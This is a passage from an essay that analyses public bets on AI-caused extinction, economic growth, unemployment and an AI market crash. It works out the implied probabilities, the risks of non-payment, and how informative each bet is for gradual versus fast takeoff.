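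Many people who worry about AI give much lower figures. In September 2026, an Irish Times columnist asked in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* whether there was any point in investing in a pension. A 10 per cent chance of never having to repay a loan due at the start of 2030 is worth only about three percentage points of interest a year. That might justify a slightly larger mortgage, but it can't justify Caplan's terms, on which someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would receive $250 and expect to lose about $168 in today's money.

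Borrowing also helps only if the borrower spends the money. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that a bet on doom can't be good for the pessimist unless he plans to spend everything he has before the debt is due, since what matters to him is how much he consumes, not how much he holds. One of Jones's readers pointed out in 2012 that a pessimist with savings can spend those first. Another wondered why survivalists weren't deeply in debt, and whether they were hedging.

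The absence of heavy borrowing is some evidence that forecasters are not nearly certain of disaster. We can infer much less from it about people who put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent, and those who want to prevent the disaster have better uses for money than spending it on themselves.

### Whether the pessimist will pay

Jones thought the pessimist's real obstacle was his own trustworthiness. Commenting on the 2017 announcement, Ted Sanders said Caplan was betting that both men or their estates would remember to settle, that interest rates would stay low and that the world wouldn't end. He considered the first the most important. Another commenter, Sam, suspected that Yudkowsky's risk of default was related to his belief in the danger, because someone who expects the world to end has less reason to keep money for afterwards.

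Even small doubts about repayment can leave no terms that benefit both sides. If a sceptic is sure of survival, a pessimist puts doom by 2030 at 10 per cent, and the real interest rate is 2 per cent, the sceptic wants at least $269 back for his $250 and the pessimist will promise at most $299. They can agree on any amount in between. But if the sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the pessimist won't pay, he needs a promise of at least $299, so neither can gain from the bet.

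Putting up cash as collateral would remove the doubt, but it would make the bet pointless for the pessimist. Colbourn would have had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, and if he had €20,000 to spare, he could have given half of it to PauseAI without betting. A pessimist needs collateral that he can keep using. One of Jones's readers suggested a mortgage, since the borrower keeps the house while using the money. Colbourn has been told that a contract securing such a bet on his house probably wouldn't hold up in court.

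Colbourn therefore prefers to rely on his reputation, which he says he values more than the sums involved. A commenter who was considering similar bets questioned this, since a damaged reputation matters little if the world is very likely to end within four years, and the money might help to prevent the disaster. Colbourn answered that he thought the world was only "maybe 60% doomed", and that burning the commons for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the trouble. Grilo trusts him partly because Grilo expects the world to look about as dangerous in 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn won't be much more tempted to keep the money than he was at the start.

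Small stakes solve the problem, because nobody is likely to ruin his reputation over $200. But in 2017 Silas Barta mocked the idea of signalling sincerity about the most important matters by betting sums that are trivial beside one's income. Yudkowsky can lose at most $100 after inflation, or less than $8 for each year of the bet. For this reason, Colbourn wanted his bet with Grilo to be much bigger than Caplan's, but he then found that guaranteeing the payment was the difficult part.

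### What survival would prove

If the world has not ended by the close of 2027, a sceptic who gave survival a probability of almost 1 would gain credit against a pessimist who gave it 54 per cent, the highest probability of survival at which the pessimist would still break even on the bet. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.54 = 1.85, or about 0.9 bits, which is nearly as much as Yudkowsky gained against Christiano on the Olympiad. The sceptic would gain 0.6 bits against someone who had put doom at 35 per cent, and only 0.15 bits against someone who had put it at 10 per cent.

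If the world ended instead, the credit would be far larger. Grilo's yearly figure implies about a four in ten million chance of extinction over the length of the bet, so a pessimist who said 50 per cent would gain about 20 bits against him. But nobody would be left to settle the bet. The sceptic will therefore win every doomsday bet that gets settled, whether the risk was one in ten million or one in three. The number of such wins means little unless one also knows what probabilities the losers gave.

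Even the 0.9 bits would mostly be about timing. Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028. He has said that he would have been more comfortable with a five-year bet, but accepted a shorter one to get the first bet of its kind agreed. If humanity survives to January 2028, he can pay Grilo and still believe that AGI is 90 per cent likely to end in doom, because AGI may not exist by then.

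A pessimist who wins such a bet would have trouble collecting, so people have looked for other stakes. A commenter on *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines* suggested staking a percentage of whatever one owns at settlement, counting influence as well as money, in case influence is still useful then. Another option is to bet on a disaster the winner could survive. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the pessimistic outcome is a collapse in world output.

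### Settling before the end

Besiroglu described another solution in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), in which two people bet on a distant question but settle early, according to how their own opinions have moved. His example used a five-year period. Barnett and Besiroglu offered two-year contracts of this kind in place of their 2030 bet.

Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about whether AI will transform the economy by 2040. Ann pays Bob $500 for a claim that will be worth $1,000 if it does, so the price is 50 per cent of the payout. After two years, each privately sends a current probability to someone they both trust, who announces the two figures together. Ann says 80 per cent and Bob says 40. The average, 60 per cent, sets the new price, so Bob buys the claim back for $600 and Ann makes $100 without waiting for 2040.

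Bob has a reason to lie. If he says 10 per cent, the average falls to 45 and Ann gets only $450, which saves him $150. Besiroglu proposes making each of them accept a further bet at the probability they reported. Ann can then buy a second $1,000 claim from Bob for $100. Bob thinks it is worth $400, so he expects to lose $300 on it, twice what he saved. If the second claim paid only $500, he would expect to lose $150, the same amount he saved. The further bet therefore has to be more than half the size of the first to deter lying.

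This would let a pessimist about extinction collect while money is still useful, if sceptics become alarmed before the end. A user called Dagon doubted that they would. People who disagree about such a question often think each other irrational, and two years without a decisive event may not bring them any closer. Dagon recommended looking for shorter-term events on which the two sides differ, a search that had taken Yudkowsky and Christiano a long time.

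MichaelStJules raised a subtler problem. If Ann had privately believed 90 per cent from the start and Bob 45, both would have accepted the price of 50. Two years later, with neither opinion changed, the average would be 67.5 and Bob would owe Ann $175. An onlooker might think events had favoured Ann, when she had only got a better price. Besiroglu replied that in any bet, the person who gets the better odds expects to gain more. That is true, but most bets eventually pay according to what happens in the world, and this one might never do so.

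### The 2008 bet

Yudkowsky's earliest doomsday bet has no date. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 announcement, "entirelyuseless", reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky must pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. LessWrong lists the bet under the bettor's earlier name, "Unknown", among those that will be decided eventually.

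As in the other bets, the sceptic paid first. But Yudkowsky keeps the $10 if no such AI ever arrives, so the sceptic doesn't win just because humanity survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if there is less than a 1 per cent chance that somebody builds the AI and humanity survives it. If he thought there was an even chance of somebody building it, he would expect to profit only if he put the chance of surviving it below 2 per cent.

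A result would therefore be much more informative than survival until 2028 or 2030. If the AI arrived and everyone lived, a sceptic who had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance, against Yudkowsky's 2 per cent, would outscore him by about 5.6 bits. The bet tests how dangerous superintelligence is, whereas Caplan's and Grilo's bets also depend on when it arrives.

This leaves the bet vague about what counts. The original wording referred to a designer who pays no attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word for building an AI whose goals are good for humanity. A reader later asked whether any attention to safety would void the bet. The bettor thought not, and said that a designer who merely tried to keep an AI confined wouldn't be attending to Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense. The bettor also took "superintelligent" to mean that everyone would agree the AI was more intelligent than any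 living person, and allowed it a week to destroy the world because Yudkowsky had never objected to that figure. The reader urged both sides to clarify the terms in public. If a company with a large safety department builds the first superintelligence and the world survives, the two sides will probably disagree about whether anyone won.

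## Bets on growth, jobs and a market crash

The winner of a bet on economic growth can usually collect, because governments publish growth figures every quarter and a boom doesn't stop anyone from paying. Such a bet is useful if a gradual takeoff and a fast one would lead to different results and both sides can tell who has won. It must also settle while the winnings are still worth having and the answer can still affect what people do.

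### The growth bet Christiano offered

Before he and Christiano settled on the Olympiad, Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own: programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano rejected the first two because he had never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one training run until humanity had dealt with the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, but thought such results only modestly undermine a view.

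Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about economic growth. In their discussion, Yudkowsky said that world output "wants to stay on a track", that only an AI able to build advanced machinery by itself could push it off that track for good, and that the world would be ending by then.

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on faster growth. He gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10 per cent before 2045. The growth would count only if both men found the accounting plausible and felt that automation was behind it, rather than, for example, recovery from a pandemic. Four years at 10 per cent make an economy 46 per cent larger, which is much easier to reach than the doubling in Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff. His figure was presumably low because of the deadline, since he gave transformative AI only a 25 per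 cent chance of arriving by 2040.

Yudkowsky would have had great trouble winning before 2045, because the four fast years could still come after years of ordinary growth. He could win early only once there was clearly no time left for them. Christiano suggested that this might mean 50 per cent growth in one year after less than 10 per cent the year before, or AI improving itself so fast that a singularity was bound to come first. On Yudkowsky's view, everyone would be about to die by then. Christiano called it unsatisfying to pay out right before the end on somewhat arbitrary conditions. Moving the deadline beyond 2045 would have raised Christiano's probability, but it would have made winning even harder for Yudkowsky.

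The deadline also makes the bet depend on when AI transforms the economy, as well as how gradually. Suppose both men think there is a 40 per cent chance that this happens by 2045. Christiano thinks two-thirds of those cases would be gradual and Yudkowsky thinks one in twenty would be, so they give the four fast years probabilities of about 27 per cent and 2 per cent. If those years happen, Christiano earns 3.7 bits. If they don't happen by 2045, Yudkowsky earns 0.4 bits, most likely because AI was late, which has nothing to do with his theory.

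Even a doubling of world output might not have changed Yudkowsky's mind about the danger of AI. In 2021 he imagined a group using a persuasive language model on Twitter to talk voters in a few rich countries into open borders and more housing. He said everyone would still die, even though these policies could double output in four years.

### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. In their bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust both sums for inflation.

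Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even if the chance of either extreme is one in six. He believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period. One reader put his chances at about 10 per cent, much of it from the risk of a war that might have little to do with AI.

To quadruple in 20 years, output has to grow by 7.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. But Karnofsky could win in very different ways:

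- Output grows by 3 per cent a year until 2032, doubles by 2036 and doubles again by 2040, as it might in a gradual takeoff.
- Output grows by 3 per cent a year until 2041 and then multiplies by 2.5 in a single year.
- A catastrophe in 2040 destroys more than two-thirds of an economy that had been growing normally.

The bet therefore tests whether change is extreme, and the result alone won't show whether it was abrupt or good. That suits Karnofsky, who wanted to cover many possibilities, but it makes the bet nearly useless for settling the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The terms also cancel the payment if a bettor dies, so no money would be owed if AI killed everyone.

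Caplan is also the judge, and he wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output passed one of the thresholds. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics miss. Karnofsky's example is AI systems building huge amounts of stuff in space for their own purposes. If Caplan can't serve, Alex Tabarrok is first in line to replace him. Letting an opponent decide works for a $5,000 bet between people with reputations to protect, but few others could copy it.

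### Thirty per cent in a year

Barnett, who had already bet Caplan on exams, also bet in 2023 that AI would make the world economy grow explosively. He made the bet with Ted Sanders, who was sceptical that AGI would arrive by 2043. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, world output or primary energy consumption in any year is more than 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak. Sanders would then owe him the value at that time of $4,000 put into a fund tracking large American companies in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes Sanders the value of $1,000 put into the same fund.

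*Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, describes a similar bet with no energy condition, in which Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500. In both bets, Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 20 per cent. Caplan wanted the stakes in shares because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum in 2043.

Barnett argues that factories can make computers much faster than people can raise children, and that copying software costs almost nothing. AI workers could therefore multiply very quickly and improve along the way. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, would get in the way. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when a builder may wait a decade for the right permits. The bet requires growth of only 30 per cent, though, which an argument against doubling doesn't rule out. One of Caplan's readers replied that countries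 that dropped their rules could outcompete those that kept them.

Yudkowsky's argument about permits is much like Caplan's. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone and Caplan expects little from it for decades, but both would bet against explosive growth. If Caplan wins this bet in 2043, that would not be evidence for his view of AI over Yudkowsky's.

If Barnett wins, the result will count against Yudkowsky, because AI will have overcome the permit barriers before any catastrophe. It will be weaker evidence for Christiano, since growth could go from 3 per cent to 30 per cent in a single year, which isn't what he means by gradual.

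World output is also an awkward measure of a change that affects some goods much more than others. A reader of *Takeoff Speeds* made this objection to Christiano's definition. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100. AI makes half of it ten times cheaper and the other half 10 per cent cheaper, so the basket costs $5 + $45 = $50 and the same income buys twice as much. If AI had made the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost about $45, and the same income would buy only 2.2 times as much. An abrupt change in what AI can do might therefore look modest in growth statistics.

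### Fifteen per cent by 2033

The largest growth bet began with a post on X by the economist Benjamin Moll in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that it won't, with Ho responsible for $200,000. The odds imply a 20 per cent chance of fast growth, the same as in Barnett's bets three years earlier, although this bet requires half the growth and runs for about seven years instead of nineteen.

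To settle the bet, the bettors will compare each quarter's output per person with the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession won't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown by almost 16 per cent from the bottom but by only 4 per cent from its peak. If official statisticians include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, they will use the third official estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't change the outcome.

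The fast-growth side wins as soon as the government publishes data showing a qualifying quarter, and the other side wins in early 2034 if none has appeared. All the sums rise with consumer prices. There is no deposit, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations, as it does in the doomsday bets. MacAskill would give his winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

This bet is much better than Caplan and Karnofsky's on settlement and timing. A yes would show that AI or something equally powerful was raising incomes quickly while people were still around to measure them, which shouldn't happen under Yudkowsky's model. A no would be harder to interpret, because AI might have arrived late, an abrupt takeoff might still be coming, or AI might be good at most things but slow to spread. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but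 described the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

### Jobs

Bets on employment can settle sooner. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, describes a bet he made with Manheim in May 2025. If the monthly American unemployment rate averages more than 8 per cent in 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to a cause that Manheim chooses. Otherwise Manheim will give $1,000 to a cause that Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even on average if the chance of unemployment that high is one in three.

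Manheim said the terms were close to fair by his own estimate, so his probability was presumably not far above a third. He took the bet mainly to put his pessimism on record, and that pessimism was only partly about AI. He also expected trouble from American economic policy, and thought the stock market might crash if AI companies stopped doing well. Grilo could therefore lose because of an ordinary recession.

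Unemployment stood at 4.6 per cent in November 2025, the highest since September 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). For Manheim to win, it would have to average 8 per cent throughout 2027, 3.4 points higher. The data source is clear, but Manheim worried about what would happen if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons. In that case, he expected that he and Grilo would choose an arbiter or call off the bet. Grilo preferred to follow the published figure but was willing to reconsider if its definition or reliability changed.

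Thomas Kwa, commenting on the post, would have taken Grilo's side for 2027. He thought robots would not be good enough by then, and that firms would find other work for people whose jobs AI had taken. But he said 2029 could be different. Grilo offered him $10,000 against $5,000 on the same question for 2029, and Kwa declined because he had no strong view. Another commenter complained that people were so eager to bet on their beliefs that they accepted odds close to their own estimates, so onlookers learn less from these bets than from ones both sides expect to profit from.

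Kwa suggested a more promising subject, energy. He thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that world energy consumption would rise by a quarter in a single year before 2035. By his account, the median AI expert gave 30 per cent and the median superforecaster less than 1. Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, which would break even at a probability of 25 per cent. Kwa expected the bet to be slightly profitable for him but declined. He suspected he could get better odds on anything so unlikely in financial markets, and said a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion. Grilo then made the same offer to the forecaster Eli Lifland.

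The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a broader wager, that the American economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. DeBoer, whom Kling quotes at length in *AI and the Economy*, chose economic indicators because people can't keep redefining them as they can "AGI". His limits are very wide (unemployment, for instance, must be no higher than 18 per cent), but he loses if any condition fails. Ten independent conditions with a 95 per cent chance each would all hold only about 60 per cent of the time. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61 per cent chance in early 2026, which is lower than one might expect with such wide limits. Yudkowsky could reasonably take deBoer's side, because he expects a fairly normal economy until an AI catastrophe.

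Milder bets provide even less evidence about takeoff. *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposed a $100 bet on jobs by September 2027. ITIF hopes that AI will raise American productivity growth from about 1 per cent a year to 2. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports a bet between two economists on whether AI will bring such a boom. Productivity growth of 2 per cent would be good news for workers, but Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept it without changing their minds about takeoff.

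### A crash by the end of 2026

In 2025, Remmelt, a forum user who wants to restrict AI companies, looked for someone to bet against an AI market crash. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash within a year and receive $25,000 if there was one. He called these odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent, but the amounts give odds of 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. Elsewhere he had guessed that the chance of a crash was 40 per cent, though without precise criteria in mind, and he said he would lower that figure if a few fixed measures decided the question. When asked why he offered the other side such poor odds, he said he wanted to make a profit. He would have given the money to people campaigning against the weakened companies.

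He found it hard to define a crash. He considered a 40 per cent slump in investment in AI start-ups, a 30 per cent fall in subscriptions to chatbots, data-centre companies failing to cover their debts, or simply a vote of forum readers. The commenter who took up the offer settled on $5,000 against $25,000, which breaks even at one in six, and on three measures. Remmelt wins if two of these happen:

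- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the fourth of 2026.

Revenue is easier to check than a general impression of a crash, but these terms require something closer to a collapse of the industry. AI shares could halve in value without meeting any of them. The terms also don't specify whether Nvidia's quarters follow the calendar or its own financial year, which ends in January.

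That ambiguity hasn't mattered. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion for the quarter to late July 2026, more than ten times the threshold. OpenAI would take in $1.6 billion in about two weeks at the rate reported in The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Anthropic would earn $400 million in a little over two days at its end-of-July rate, reported in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Remmelt has in effect lost, although the bet formally runs until the end of 2026.

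His loss is weak evidence about takeoff. A collapse would have counted against Christiano, who expects heavy and growing investment in AI. But a collapse was unlikely on both men's views, so they would have had no reason to bet against each other on it.

### Events that would separate the two views

The bets that settle soonest are the least informative about takeoff:

| Bet or offer | Probability implied | Latest date | Who or what decides | Separates gradual from fast takeoff? |
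|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt's crash bet | 17% | End of 2026 | Company revenue | No |
| Manheim and Grilo, unemployment | 33% | January 2028 | Official US figures | No |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's, 15% growth | 20% | Early 2034 | Official US figures | Partly |
| Barnett with Sanders and Caplan, 30% growth | 20% | January 2043 | World output (or energy use, for Sanders) | Partly |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | 17% | End of 2044 | Caplan | No |
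| Christiano's offer to Yudkowsky | 25% | 2045 | Both men | Yes, if AI transforms the economy by then |

In 2021, Christiano said he expected that, well before output doubles, Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip factories would expand so fast that they drove up the price of everything they bought. He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected this to rise to trillions, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, though he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on. He didn't count high share prices as a sign of this kind of expansion, since Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

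Revenue is a better subject. At the rates reported in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of a little over $100 billion a year. Bettors could use published accounts to settle a bet on AI companies' combined revenue passing $1 trillion, though they would have to avoid counting a dollar twice when a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on computing. Christiano could collect years before the economy doubled. Yudkowsky would again have to wait for a deadline, and might win only because AI had stalled.

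A bet on the order of two events would treat Christiano and Yudkowsky more equally. They could bet on whether AI revenue passes $1 trillion a year before some laboratory hands all its research over to AI, and return the stakes if neither has happened by 2035. Slow progress would then cancel the bet instead of deciding it. If Christiano gave revenue a two-thirds chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it one-third, either result would favor the winner's forecast by one bit, or 2 to 1.

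Yudkowsky might object that disaster would follow within weeks of a laboratory automating all its research, so he would still have no time to spend the money. The bettors could choose an earlier sign, such as AI doing half the research, but they would have to agree on how to measure half. Outsiders would also depend on the laboratory to tell them it had happened.
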